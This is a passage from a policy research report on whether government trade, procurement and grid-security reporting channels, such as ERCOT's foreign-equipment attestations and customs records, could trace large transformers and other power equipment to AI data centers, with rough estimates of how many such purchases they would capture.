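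In 2025 the government extended its steel tariffs to many finished products that contain steel, including transformers. Importers then had to declare the value of the steel and where it had been melted, so customs learned more about the supplier but nothing about the buyer.

Antidumping cases provide more detail about individual sales. Since 2012 the United States has charged duties on Korean transformers of 60 MVA or more that sell below fair value. To calculate the duties, Commerce asks the exporters it examines to report their American sales, including prices and customers. Those records could connect a particular Korean transformer to its buyer. But Commerce keeps the business details confidential, and because it collects them to compare prices, it has no reason to ask whether the customer trains AI models.

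### What DOE had to borrow in 2022

The Energy Department's own study shows that little of this information reached the department, which is responsible for the grid. Its *Electric Grid Supply Chain Review* (2022), which Nguyen and colleagues wrote for President Biden's wider review of American supply chains, took its import share and its figure for factory use from Commerce's 2020 investigation. It relied on commercial market reports for the number of transformers buyers wanted. Those reports put North American demand for power transformers of all sizes at 1,300 units in 2020 and forecast US demand for about 900 large ones in 2027.

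The review used 100 MVA as its threshold for a "large" transformer, noting that some market reports use 60 and that the industry had no standard definition. The threshold would also affect which purchases a future record included. A campus's twelve 100 MVA units would be counted if the threshold were "100 or more", but not if it were "more than 100", as in the top tariff band.

All 14 listed contributors worked for equipment makers or national laboratories, which made sense for a study of factories, steel and components, but none represented a transformer buyer. The review attributed rising demand mainly to old equipment, growing electricity use and renewable energy. Data centers may have been included in growing electricity use, but the study didn't list them separately.

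DOE could describe the national market this way without knowing where individual transformers went. Nobody could have used Commerce's national totals to locate the large Chinese transformers that Bardin asked about in 2021.

### Would the 2026 funding reveal the user?

On April 20, 2026, Trump declared grid equipment essential to national defense in the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 303 lets the government pay to expand production it thinks the market won't provide. The determination covers transformers, substations, high-voltage circuit breakers, protective relays and electrical steel, along with the materials and tools for making them, according to PRIA's *U.S. Grid Gear Gets Defense Boost Against Foreign Suppliers* (2026). The determination also waives several of section 303's usual conditions on such spending.

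Biden had already authorized the same kind of support for transformers in June 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Supply Chain Crisis Facing the Nation's Electric Grid* (2022).

DOE can offer grants, loans and promises to buy, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Defense Production Act determination itself doesn't require companies to do anything, according to Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*. *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*, in the construction magazine ENR, reported that DOE had not named any projects or funding when the Federal Register published the determination in late April.

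How DOE spends this money will determine whether it leaves a record of the final user. A grant to a transformer factory would normally produce reports on construction, jobs and output. DOE could also require the factory to report its customers, but the determination doesn't oblige it to. A loan would work much the same way. If DOE bought transformers itself, it would at least know where it sent them.

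Priority orders are more promising. In March 2026, Trump gave DOE authority to allocate contracts for energy needs under Title I, another part of the Defense Production Act, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. Title I lets the government make a supplier accept an important order and fill it ahead of others. To justify moving one order forward, officials need to know which project it serves and when the project needs the equipment. If a developer asked for priority for its AI campus, the file would probably identify the buyer, site, purpose and required delivery date.

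That would be a good record, but it would cover only a few projects. Developers who could wait, or who had already bought a transformer from someone else's canceled project, would have no reason to apply, and those trying to hide a site would have a strong reason not to. Priority orders could help DOE understand ordinary AI demand, but they would be a poor way to find undeclared sites.

DOE's other work since April has focused on supply. In June it asked whether efficiency standards due in 2029 would strain makers of distribution transformers, the smaller units that serve customers. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2026) requested voluntary comments on factory capacity, materials and costs. In August Jereza announced plans for a program of up to $375 million to support domestic production, reuse old equipment and standardize designs. She expected it to reduce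 imports and lead times by up to 10%.

Standardizing transformers would help the grid but could make them harder to track. A detailed order for a custom-built transformer now reveals something about where it is going. If DOE persuades buyers to accept a few common designs, developers could more easily move transformers between sites or buy them from stock. Orders would then reveal less about destinations, and the government would have to ask buyers directly.

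### The inverter decision

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can keep a product off the American market without knowing who wants to buy it. In August, it added foreign-made connected inverters to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. Inverters turn direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. Mercom India's *Trump Restricts Use of Foreign-made Equipment in US Power Grid* explains that new models of listed equipment can't get the authorization they generally need before anyone can import or sell them.

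The FCC authorizes each model rather than each sale, so a manufacturer applies once, with test results and technical details, and can then sell any number of identical units. If the FCC refuses, the model can't be sold to any solar farm or data center. This is much easier to run than reviewing each purchase, and buyers don't have to reveal their plans.

The FCC's files can show which company makes an inverter and how the device communicates, but not how many went to an AI campus. FCC authorization would also be a poor fit for transformers. The FCC regulates devices that emit radio-frequency energy, which includes electronics such as a transformer's wireless monitor but not its steel core and copper coils. And because large transformers are custom-built, there is often no standard model to authorize.

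## Does any government already make buyers report grid equipment?

Texas requires companies registered with the operator of the state's main power grid to report critical equipment they buy from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, and 261 had reported some by July 24, 2026. A data center that only consumes electricity doesn't have to report, but it must answer other questions before it can connect. India requires permits and tests for some imported power equipment, Lithuania limits remote access by foreign manufacturers, and the European Union is considering restrictions on high-risk suppliers.

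### How the Texas duty grew

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state, under the supervision of the Public Utility Commission of Texas. In 2021 the state passed the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act, which restricts foreign access to that grid and other critical infrastructure. According to *Equipment Restrictions In ERCOT* (Gamache, Edney and colleagues, 2025), the act prohibits an agreement only if it would give direct or remote access to the infrastructure, or control of it, to a company with ties to China, Iran, North Korea, Russia or any other country the governor designates. The 2021 act therefore didn't stop a company from buying a Chinese transformer, as long as the seller had no access to it or control of it afterward.

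In 2023, the Texas Legislature made reporting a condition of operating on the grid. A company must report each purchase of critical equipment or services from a supplier with those ties, and attest that the supplier won't gain access to or control of the equipment. Access that the buyer allows for warranty and support is exempt. Companies already operating in Texas also had to report purchases from the previous five years.

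In 2025 the Texas Legislature added penalties of up to $1 million per violation for omitting required information or knowingly giving false information. It also let ERCOT demand more detail to check an answer, and ask the attorney general to investigate.

ERCOT's detailed rules took effect on May 1, 2024, after months of argument with the industry. The power company Calpine wanted an exhaustive list of the equipment that counted as critical. Others said they might be unable to assess their equipment properly and vouch for its security, according to ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2024). The report records the version of the rules that a stakeholder committee endorsed that February.

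### What a buyer reports

That version defines critical equipment as equipment that can be reached over a network, can be used as a way into the grid's systems, and is important enough that its failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. ERCOT borrowed some of this wording from NERC, so the Texas rule, much like CIP-013, doesn't cover the steel and copper of a transformer, though it can cover a transformer with networked controls.

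The Texas rule is clearer about minority stakes than the federal order. A company generally counts as tied to a designated company if either owns 20% or more of the other, unless the holding is purely passive.

ERCOT's *Section 16* (2026) requires buyers to report what they know and what they would have learned from a reasonable inquiry into "clearly evident, non-obscure information." If the seller promises in the contract that no designated company made the equipment, the buyer normally doesn't have to inquire further. Buyers may still have to report a transformer from a trusted maker if it plainly contains a networked part from a listed country, such as a Chinese controller.

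The buyer must report within 180 days of the purchase. If that period starts when the buyer signs the contract, ERCOT would learn of a large transformer long before it arrived. But ERCOT's definition of a purchase also includes a lease or the receipt of equipment, so some buyers may count from delivery.

The ERCOT (2024) reporting form is four pages long. The buyer gives its own name and address and, for each purchase:

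- a description of the equipment
- the supplier and the country it is tied to
- the date of purchase
- a general account of how the equipment relates to running the grid
- the measures that keep the supplier out

This covers the maker and the buyer, two of the seven fields in an end-use record. The rating appears only if the buyer chooses to include it in the description. ERCOT doesn't ask where the equipment will run, when it will enter service or who will use the power. It doesn't yet ask how many units the company bought, but it plans to.

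### What the reports show

ERCOT's general counsel gave Texas lawmakers the latest figures in *Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act (LSIPA)* (Seely, 2026). ERCOT had received 2,088 equipment attestations by July 24, 2026. Companies reported no covered purchases in 1,827 of them and reported equipment in the other 261. None reported buying services. China accounted for 99% of the reported equipment and Russia for the rest.

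Of the 261 companies, 217 were registered only as owners of power plants, batteries or similar resources, and five only as transmission or distribution utilities. Batteries and inverters top the list of what they bought, and transformers are third. The list also includes solar panels, which have no network connection of their own, so some owners have probably reported more than the definition requires. ERCOT plans to publish clearer categories and hold a workshop on them.

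The figures count companies, so they don't show how many Chinese transformers Texas has. ERCOT also treats the details on the forms as confidential information about critical infrastructure, so the public can see only totals.

ERCOT struggled to get companies to file at all. Even companies that bought nothing have to file, and seven months after the first deadline, ERCOT's *Notice of Widespread Noncompliance with Reporting and Attestation* (2025) warned that more than 500 had not. Of the 1,704 companies that owed a report by October 28, 2024, 625 filed on time, 953 filed late and 126 never answered. ERCOT expelled 44 of those 126, all of which had registered only for access to its market data. Another 73 either left or lost their registration for a different breach, and the remaining nine cases were still open in July 2026.

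A reported purchase doesn't trigger a ban. All 261 companies attested that their suppliers would have no unauthorized access, but this is weak evidence because answering otherwise would have meant admitting a violation. Each week, ERCOT checks a sample of companies by comparing their answers about ownership with reports from the business-data firm Dun & Bradstreet. If the two don't match, ERCOT asks for an explanation and can refer the company to the state or expel it. It has expelled one company over the substance of its answers, after the company attested that an affiliate with foreign ties would have access to ERCOT's systems.

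In April 2026 senators complained that companies could avoid naming the country an affiliate was tied to, according to Texas Scorecard's *Texas Senators Probe Foreign Threats, Data Centers in Sweeping Grid Security Hearing*. In the figures Seely presented at that hearing, half the affiliates were "indeterminate". By July that share had fallen to 4%, and the shares for China, Russia and Iran had all risen. ERCOT could evidently get the missing answers once it had a reason to ask.

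### Does a data center have to report?

The duty applies to "market participants", the companies that register with ERCOT to generate, deliver, sell or trade power. A data center that only buys its electricity from one of them is a customer, so the duty doesn't apply to it. In July, Seely's questions for lawmakers included whether to bring "large computational loads" under the act, a question that wasn't on his April list.

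Some of a campus's equipment could still show up. Suppose the 1,000 MW campus from the earlier example connects to ERCOT's grid in Texas.

If the local utility owns the main substation, the utility must report any covered Chinese equipment in it. If the developer owns the substation and only consumes power, nobody has to report it. A sister company that runs gas turbines or batteries connected to the grid would have to register and report Chinese controls on its own equipment, but not what the developer bought for the data halls.

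A campus can also register as a "load resource", which earns money by cutting its demand when the grid is short of power. The developer Priority Power asked ERCOT to exempt these sites. The committee's version still covers them, but only for the equipment that exchanges data and instructions with ERCOT, so they don't have to report their transformers.

Korean transformers would generate no report in any of these cases unless they contained a networked part from a listed country.

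### What Texas asks large users

Texas does require information from data centers under a separate law, Senate Bill 6 of June 2025, which concerns their effect on the grid and covers new or expanded sites with more than 75 MW of demand. According to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*, a developer must prove a legal interest in the site, such as ownership or a lease, pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and make a financial commitment. It must also disclose any backup generators on the site and whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas.

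The question about similar requests matters because developers can ask for power in several places and build in only one. ERCOT had about 410,000 MW of proposed large loads in April 2026, much of it for data centers, and many of these projects will surely never be built.

ERCOT has begun to study these requests in batches. To get a request into the first batch, a developer's representative must swear to a ten-page attestation (ERCOT 2026). The developer must also supply a dynamic model, which simulates how the site would respond to grid disturbances. ERCOT dropped 47 requests because it had not received a model for them by July 10, and counted about 205,000 MW as eligible (ERCOT 2026). ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) describes a process that runs from the first request through the day the site is energized, so ERCOT should also learn that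 date.

In July the commission and ERCOT asked lawmakers for more authority over data centers (Weber, *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*, 2026). On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott directed the two bodies to audit every data center seeking a connection before any of the projects can move forward (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), developers must disclose their financial assistance, power use and on-site generation, water use and cooling, measures to limit the impact on local communities, and ownership.

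These rules would together give Texas much of an end-use record, split across two files. The file on large users lists each site, its owner, its demand and its starting date. The file on equipment lists the maker and the buyer, but only for suppliers from the listed countries. The two overlap mainly when a data center's owner also owns a power plant. Neither file necessarily includes the name of the AI company that rents the computers.

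### India, the European Union and Lithuania

India's Ministry of Power issued its rule on July 2, 2020, two months after Trump's first order. It requires all equipment and parts imported for the country's power system to be tested in India for hidden malware. Imports from "prior reference" countries, or from companies under their control, also need the government's advance permission. R. K. Singh, the power minister at the time, said he wouldn't give permission for imports from China or Pakistan. In October 2021 India's Central Electricity Authority added cybersecurity guidelines, in which it told power companies to buy computerized equipment from trusted sources or have it tested before installing it.

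An Indian importer seeking permission has to apply before the purchase, whereas a Texas buyer can report it almost six months afterward. India's rule also covers parts that a local factory will build into other products, which the American definition of "foreign-produced" may not cover.

The European Commission made its proposal on January 20, 2026, as part of a revised Cybersecurity Act. It would let the EU designate high-risk suppliers and restrict the use of their digital components in 18 critical sectors, including energy. The sectors come from an existing cybersecurity directive that also covers data center operators, so the EU could apply the restrictions to a data center without deciding whether it was part of the grid. The proposal concerns information and communications technology, so it would affect a transformer's controller but not the rest of the transformer. It will not be binding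 until the European Parliament and the member governments agree on a text.

Lithuania's law is the narrowest. Passed in November 2024 and in effect since May 2025, it bars manufacturers based in countries Lithuania considers a threat (in practice, China) from remotely accessing the controls of solar, wind and storage plants above 100 kilowatts. A plant's owner can keep a Chinese inverter if the manufacturer can't access it remotely. A large battery installation at a data center might count as a storage plant, but the site's transformers wouldn't.

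| Place | What triggers the rule | Who has to act | What officials learn | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Buying networked grid equipment tied to a listed country | The buyer, if registered with ERCOT | Buyer, supplier, equipment type, purchase date | Reporting since 2024 |
| India | Importing equipment or parts for the power system | The importer | Item, origin and test results | Ordered in 2020; guidelines added in 2021 |
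| European Union | Using digital components from a designated supplier | The operator of the infrastructure | Not settled | Proposed in January 2026 |
| Lithuania | A manufacturer's remote access to a plant's controls | The plant's owner | Whether the manufacturer can reach the controls | In effect since May 2025 |

### Buyer, seller or device

Texas puts its duty on the buyer, so ERCOT gets a list of buyers' names. But the duty depends heavily on the seller, whose written promise can end the buyer's inquiry. India places a duty on the importer and also requires a test of the device. The EU proposal would assess suppliers and require operators to avoid the banned ones, and an operator that did so might never have to describe what it bought instead.

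Lithuania's rule covers the device's connection to the outside world, and so does part of the FCC's restriction on foreign inverters, under which the manufacturer seeks approval for a model. Such rules can work well for security without any official knowing who owns the equipment. Texas has the most useful model for tracking purchases, but its reports cover only equipment tied to the countries it distrusts, and the owners of most large AI sites don't have to file them.

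### Why an import check looks inward

A government can question an importer because the goods cross its border, and an operator because the company does business on its territory. Neither power covers equipment shipped between two other countries. If a Korean factory ships five 300 MVA transformers to an AI campus in the Persian Gulf, there is no American customs entry, no Indian laboratory test and no report to ERCOT, even if an American company owns the campus.

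The Texas rule doesn't cover the whole state. El Paso and parts of the Panhandle and East Texas are on other grids, so a utility there could buy a Chinese transformer without telling ERCOT, unless it had also registered to do business on ERCOT's grid.

A country that exports transformers can learn more about where they go, because export declarations give a destination. South Korea could in principle list the countries that buy its largest transformers, and might be willing to share the list with an ally. But a transformer built in China for a Chinese data center crosses no border, so it leaves no import or export record. A government checking whether China was keeping to an AI agreement would most want to know about such transformers, but could learn of them only from China or from intelligence.

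## How much of the equipment bought for AI would these channels see?

The 2026 order might apply to about 8 of every 100 large transformers bought for American AI sites, though the figure could be anywhere from 2 to 27 depending on the assumptions. The number is low because few of these transformers come from China. Customs records would cover perhaps 70 to 90 of the 100, but would not identify them as AI purchases. If officials investigated every order for a large transformer, about nine in ten could be for buyers outside AI. Sites that generate their own power are even harder to track, because many may not need large transformers until they connect to the grid.

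### Where large transformers come from

The best official figures are in the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Large Power Transformers from South Korea* (2024), a review of the antidumping duties on Korean units of 60 MVA or more. U.S. customers bought 175,750 MVA of transformers in that size range in 2023, 18.5% more than in 2021. Domestic factories supplied 29.2% of this capacity and imports about 71%.

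Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles* gives the 80% mentioned earlier, but for "power transformers", a category that can start well below 60 MVA. Estimates for the smaller distribution transformers differ even more. Wood Mackenzie puts imports at 50% of supply, while the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* puts them at 25% to 30%. The two estimates probably measure different things.

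American factories had a combined capacity of 66,174 MVA in 2023, or 38% of what the country bought that year. According to Transformers Magazine's *US Faces 30 % transformer shortfall in 2025*, manufacturers have announced $1.8 billion of expansion in North America since 2023. Some of that expansion may be in Mexico or Canada, whose output would still count as imports.

Imports also arrived sooner. The U.S. International Trade Commission found that lead times in 2023 averaged three years from domestic producers and a year and a half from importers. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* reports that some units take up to five years to arrive, while AI companies want sites running in under 18 months. That schedule gives developers a good reason to buy abroad, so AI sites probably import a larger share of their transformers than utilities do.

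South Korea was the largest source of big transformers in 2017, but the Commission keeps its recent share confidential. The other main sources in 2023 were Mexico, the Netherlands, Brazil, Croatia, China, Poland and Canada. Rystad Energy's *US executive order targets Chinese grid hardware* (2026) gives more recent figures for transformers of all sizes. South Korea, Mexico and Canada together supplied 48% of US transformer imports by value in the 12 months to June 2026, and China supplied 3%. China's share of circuit breakers was under 1%.

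### Did 8,000 large Chinese transformers arrive in 2025?

Other figures make China look much more important. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States imported more than 8,000 "high-power" Chinese transformers in the first ten months of 2025, up from fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022. The numbers came from Wood Mackenzie via Bloomberg, and many other outlets repeated them.

Most of these can't have been large transformers as the Commission defines them. If every large transformer sold in the United States in 2023 had been the minimum size, 60 MVA, the market would have been about 2,900 units. China alone is unlikely to have shipped almost three times as many two years later.

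Judging by price, too, most of the 8,000 units must be much smaller than the transformers in a campus's main substation. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, from the Coalition for Prosperous America, a group that campaigns for tariffs, puts Chinese imports under the transformer heading at $3.6 billion for 2025. Even if the 8,000 units accounted for all of that money, they would have cost an average of $450,000 each. The Western Area Power Administration paid nearly $3 million for its one Chinese transformer in 2017, and prices have risen a lot since then. The growth may well be real, but we can learn little from it about main substation transformers.

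The Coalition puts China's share of transformer imports at 10% in 2025, but the listing published by Wove shows that the tariff heading also covers static converters and inductors. A phone charger, for example, is a static converter. The breadth of the heading also weakens the Coalition's suspicion that Chinese transformers are reaching the United States through Vietnam. Chinese exports to Vietnam and Vietnamese exports to the United States grew by similar amounts between 2020 and 2025, but those figures combine chargers with substation equipment.

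The highest estimate is in Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment*, which puts China's share near 30% in "some transformer and switchgear categories" without naming them.

### What data centers are buying

None of these national figures is specific to AI sites. Bloomberg (2026) asked data center companies where they got their electrical equipment, but most declined to comment.

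There is decent evidence that data centers buy more from China than utilities do. In Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment*, Ben Boucher explains that utilities have largely avoided Chinese suppliers since the 2020 order, while data centers have used them to shorten the wait. He adds that this is happening especially at 100 MVA and above, where the shortage is worst. (The same release states that China represents "almost all" bulk-power imports, which can only be true among the 24 countries the order affects.)

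Chinese companies also sell data centers the smaller equipment that the order probably excludes. Morgan Stanley's analysts found that China's exports of low- and medium-voltage equipment to the United States go mainly to data centers, according to *Chinese transformer exports to US data centers surge, Morgan Stanley reports*. One supplier, JST, reportedly won about $100 million of orders from US AI data centers in 2025 and expected to double that in 2026. Faster delivery is again part of the attraction, since medium-voltage switchgear takes almost a year to arrive from Schneider, ABB or Siemens but four to six months from Asian makers.

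Korean companies seem to be doing well in the market for the largest transformers. In September 2026 Hyosung disclosed transformer contracts with two hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud data centers. Rystad Energy gives their value as $285.3 billion, which must mean million, since all US imports under the transformer heading came to $35.4 billion in 2025. The corrected figure equals about 41% of the $691 million in transformers above 10 MVA that South Korea exported to the United States in 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ultra-High Voltage Transformer Exports to U.S. Surpass 1 Trillion Won*. But Hyosung also has a factory in Memphis, so some of these transformers may never pass through customs.

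Bloomberg's *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion* (2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie forecast that data centers will account for $65 billion of a $215 billion US equipment market by 2030, or 30%. Accounts of the forecast disagree about the starting point. Bloomberg gives $2.6 billion for 2025, while Marshall's *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (2026) gives $20 billion, which is consistent with the tripling in its title. Storrow's *Data centers order more power equipment than ever before* (2026) reports that data centers ordered more electrical equipment from GE Vernova in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025.

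There appears to be no published figure for large transformers alone, but a rough estimate is possible. The research firm Sightline Climate reported that data centers drawing up to 12,000 MW were due to open in the United States in 2026. At five 300 MVA units per 1,000 MW, as in the earlier example, they would need 60 units with a total capacity of 18,000 MVA, or about 10% of what the country bought in 2023. Only a third of those data centers were under construction by April, and a third of the capacity would need only about 3% of the 2023 total. However, a transformer ordered now is for a site that will open in 2028 or so, when developers plan to be building much more. A reasonable rough estimate is 10% for today's orders, and 30% is possible by the end of the decade.

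### Of 100 transformers, how many would the order cover?

Suppose AI developers in the United States, and the utilities that serve them, buy 100 transformers of 60 MVA or more for AI sites.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought for AI sites | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Share imported | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Number imported | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Share of imports from Covered Foreign Entities | 3% | 10% | 30% |
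| Number the order could cover | 2 | 8 | 27 |

The low case assumes that AI developers buy like everyone else. It uses the Commission's import share for 2023 and Rystad's 3% for China.

The middle case uses Wood Mackenzie's 80% for imports. The 10% for China is a guess, based on what Boucher observed, that AI sites buy Chinese equipment about three times as often as the average importer. The Coalition's figure is also 10%, but this is a coincidence because it covers a different set of products.

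The high case assumes that developers in a hurry import nearly everything, and that Digital Watch's 30% applies to their largest transformers. Both assumptions are guesses at the upper end of what seems plausible.

All three cases treat China as the only Covered Foreign Entity that matters and assume that DOE counts a campus's main substation as part of the bulk-power system. If DOE brought back its 2020 voltage test, the share of equipment these channels would see would be close to zero in every case. DOE could also raise the share by defining ownership broadly. Rystad Energy warns that a broad definition could extend to factories in South Korea or Mexico that depend on Chinese capital or components, and those countries supply far more transformers than China does.

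A site can be found through just one transformer, so the odds per site may be better than the odds per unit. In the middle case, a 1,000 MW campus with five large transformers would have a 34% chance of owning at least one Chinese unit if each came from a randomly chosen maker. If all five came from the same company, the chance would be 8%, the same as for a single unit. Developers are more likely to order from one company, but the true figure is probably between the two.

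These are the chances that DOE *could* act on a purchase. Without a duty to report, it might hear about far fewer purchases than it could act on. A developer who wanted to avoid attention could also buy Korean equipment.

Customs entries cover many more units. They include all of the 70 to 90 imported units, often with the buyer's name, but not the 10 to 30 that American factories build. Most purchases would not appear in the Texas equipment reports.

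### How many flagged orders would be false alarms?

Suppose officials could see every order for a large transformer, whatever its origin, and wanted to pick out the ones for AI. Of 1,000 orders for one transformer each, assume that 100 are for AI sites, 700 for utilities and power plants, 150 for factories, and 50 for other data centers, including cryptocurrency mines.

If officials know only the rating and the buyer, they cannot reliably rule out any buyer, even a utility. All 1,000 orders therefore stay on the list, and 900 of them are false alarms.

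A site address would help a great deal, because officials could compare it with maps and satellite images and rule out orders for existing substations or half-built car plants. Assume this rules out 90% of the utility orders and 60% of the factory orders, but none of the orders for other data centers, which look much like AI data centers from above, and that it wrongly rules out 10 AI orders because the address given is a warehouse or an old substation.

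Officials could use the final user's name to rule out most of the remaining utilities and factories. They could also rule out some of the other data centers, though a large cloud company might run AI and ordinary computing at the same site.

| What officials know | AI orders left | Utilities and power plants | Factories | Other data centers | Share that is for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating and buyer | 100 | 700 | 150 | 50 | 10% |
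| Site address too | 90 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 33% |
| Address and final user | 90 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 72% |

The clearance rates are invented, but the results should fall in the same order for any sensible rates. If 30% of orders were for AI and the other buyers kept the same proportions, the three shares would be 30%, 66% and 91%.

The final-user field works only if buyers fill it in honestly. Someone hiding an AI site would name an unrelated business, such as a furniture company, and officials would clear an order they were looking for. An address is harder to fake because a truck has to haul a machine weighing hundreds of tons to a real place, which a satellite can later photograph.

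Chinese origin would narrow the list about as well as knowing every address. If 80% of the 1,000 transformers are imports and 3% of those are Chinese, 24 units are Chinese. In the middle case, 8 of those 24, or a third, are for AI. This works only because utilities avoid Chinese suppliers and data centers don't, and it misses the other 92 AI orders.

An order for several identical transformers might be another clue. Factories make an average of only about 1.3 large transformers from each design, according to the Energy Department presentation *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026). An order for five identical 300 MVA units would therefore stand out, even if the buyer gave no reason for it. But utilities also sometimes buy in batches, under long-term agreements that let them reorder similar designs, so such an order would justify asking questions but not much more.

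Officials would also have to decide when an order begins. The U.S. International Trade Commission describes buyers paying to reserve production slots, and in 2024 manufacturers were taking reservations for 2025 and 2026. A developer could reserve a slot before choosing a site. A record made then would be early but would lack an address, which is the information this example mainly relies on.

### Sites that generate their own power

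A campus that makes its own electricity doesn't need a transformer to step down from a 345 kV line until it connects to one. Many developers now plan to start with on-site power because a grid connection can take years. By mid-2026, Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* had identified 59 US data centers planning about 90,000 MW of on-site generation in total, more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the country. Developers announced 92% of that on-site generation after the start of 2025.

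Only about 2,000 MW of this on-site power was operating, at four projects, with three-quarters of it at xAI's Colossus sites in and around Memphis. The 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks have a total capacity of 19,600 MW, so on-site power is perhaps a tenth of the capacity now running, although the two lists don't match exactly. Thomas expects around 3,000 MW by the end of 2026 and between 5,000 and 13,000 MW by the end of 2027, depending on permits and construction.

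These sites still need transformers, but often smaller ones. Only one of the projects Thomas reviewed plans to use heavy-duty turbines. The others rely on many small machines, such as the 620 gas engines of 3 to 5 MW each that will power the Stargate Frontier campus in Texas. An engine that size needs a transformer of only a few MVA, if it needs one at all. Even a 42 MW turbine needs a transformer of about 45 or 50 MVA, below the 60 MVA at which the Commission starts counting.

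If a quarter of AI capacity did not use large transformers, the middle-case figure would fall from 8 in 100 to about 6 in 100 of all AI capacity. The drop might be temporary. Meta's El Paso site, for example, is due to run on 813 small generators for its first five years and may then connect to the local grid.

The order lists much of the equipment these sites buy instead.

| Equipment | On the order's list? | Suppliers to these sites |
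|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | Yes | GE Vernova, Caterpillar, ProEnergy |
| Gas engines with generators | Yes, as large or small generators | Caterpillar, INNIO Jenbacher |
| Fuel cells | Not by name | Bloom Energy |
| Batteries | Yes | Tesla, among others |
| Transformers | Only "substation transformers" | Mostly undisclosed |
| Switchgear | High-voltage breakers and protective relays | Mostly undisclosed |
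| Synchronous condensers | Not by name | ABB |

Synchronous condensers are heavy spinning machines that steady the voltage. ABB is supplying 35 more of them, along with prefabricated electrical rooms, to VoltaGrid, the company building the Frontier power plant.

Being on the list matters only for equipment in the bulk-power system, which almost certainly doesn't include a plant that serves one campus and has no grid connection. Even if it did, DOE would find few Chinese suppliers to object to. Five companies made 94% of the generating capacity whose maker Thomas could identify. Four are American, and the fifth, INNIO Jenbacher, makes its engines in Austria.

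Batteries are the exception. AI training makes a site's demand jump faster than an engine can respond, so many of these plants include large batteries to absorb the swings. China supplied half of US lithium-ion battery imports by value in the year to June 2026, according to Rystad Energy. Rystad thinks the order extends to batteries on a data center's own side of the meter, a broader reading than some lawyers give it. If Rystad is right, DOE would be more likely to notice an AI campus through its batteries than through its transformers.

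The order might not cover equipment at a plant that is built off the grid and connects later. As printed in the Federal Register, it restricts the purchase and installation of new equipment for the bulk-power system, and its main power over installed equipment applies only to machines from before August 26, 2026. On a literal reading, equipment that a developer installs off the grid in 2027 and connects in 2032 fits neither description. DOE might answer that connecting the equipment counts as installing it.

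State environmental agencies may know more about these sites than DOE does. Running gas turbines generally requires an air permit, and Thomas found that the permits often list the exact models and capacities at a named location. Agencies can therefore identify the generating equipment and its maker, often before it is running, without asking about transformers.

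## Have emergency and industrial-survey powers been applied to AI before?

Each kind of power has been applied to AI once, both times by President Biden in 2023. He extended an existing cyber emergency to cover foreigners who train large AI models on American cloud services, and he used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers and owners of large computing clusters report to the Commerce Department. Commerce collected some data through one compulsory survey in January 2024, but President Trump revoked Biden's order a year later, before Commerce had finished either of its permanent rules. Since then, the main federal effort has been a set of voluntary energy surveys of data centers.

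### From hackers to AI training

On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities. The order doesn't mention AI. It was about foreign hackers who rent American servers, use them for an attack and move on before investigators can get the records. Its legal basis was IEEPA, as it was for the grid orders, and the emergency over malicious hacking that President Obama declared in 2015.

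Commerce missed the deadline. It asked for preliminary comments in September 2021 and still hadn't proposed a rule on October 30, 2023, when Biden signed EO 14110, a broad order on AI. That order also told Commerce to make cloud companies report any foreigner who used their computers to train a large model "that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity".

That odd wording follows from the legal basis. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden described the new order as a further step in the 2015 emergency. That emergency was about hacking, so he could use it for AI only by connecting the AI to hacking.

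### What cloud companies would have had to do

Commerce's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published the proposed rule on January 29, 2024. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a cloud company would have had to:

- collect a name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and internet addresses from every new customer
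- verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it
- keep the identity records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account
- make foreign resellers run the same checks, and drop any that didn't within 30 days
- certify each year that its program was up to date

The company would also have had to report foreign training runs. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, this duty depended on the company's "knowledge" of a run. BIS defined knowledge to include awareness that a run was highly probable, so a company couldn't avoid reporting by deliberately not asking. In the preamble, BIS says a report would contain the customer's identifying details and the existence of the run. The list omits the location of the computers, which the cloud company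 would know.

The proposal set no numerical threshold for AI models. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions later and update them as the technology changed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover all sufficiently large models, even those with little connection to hacking.

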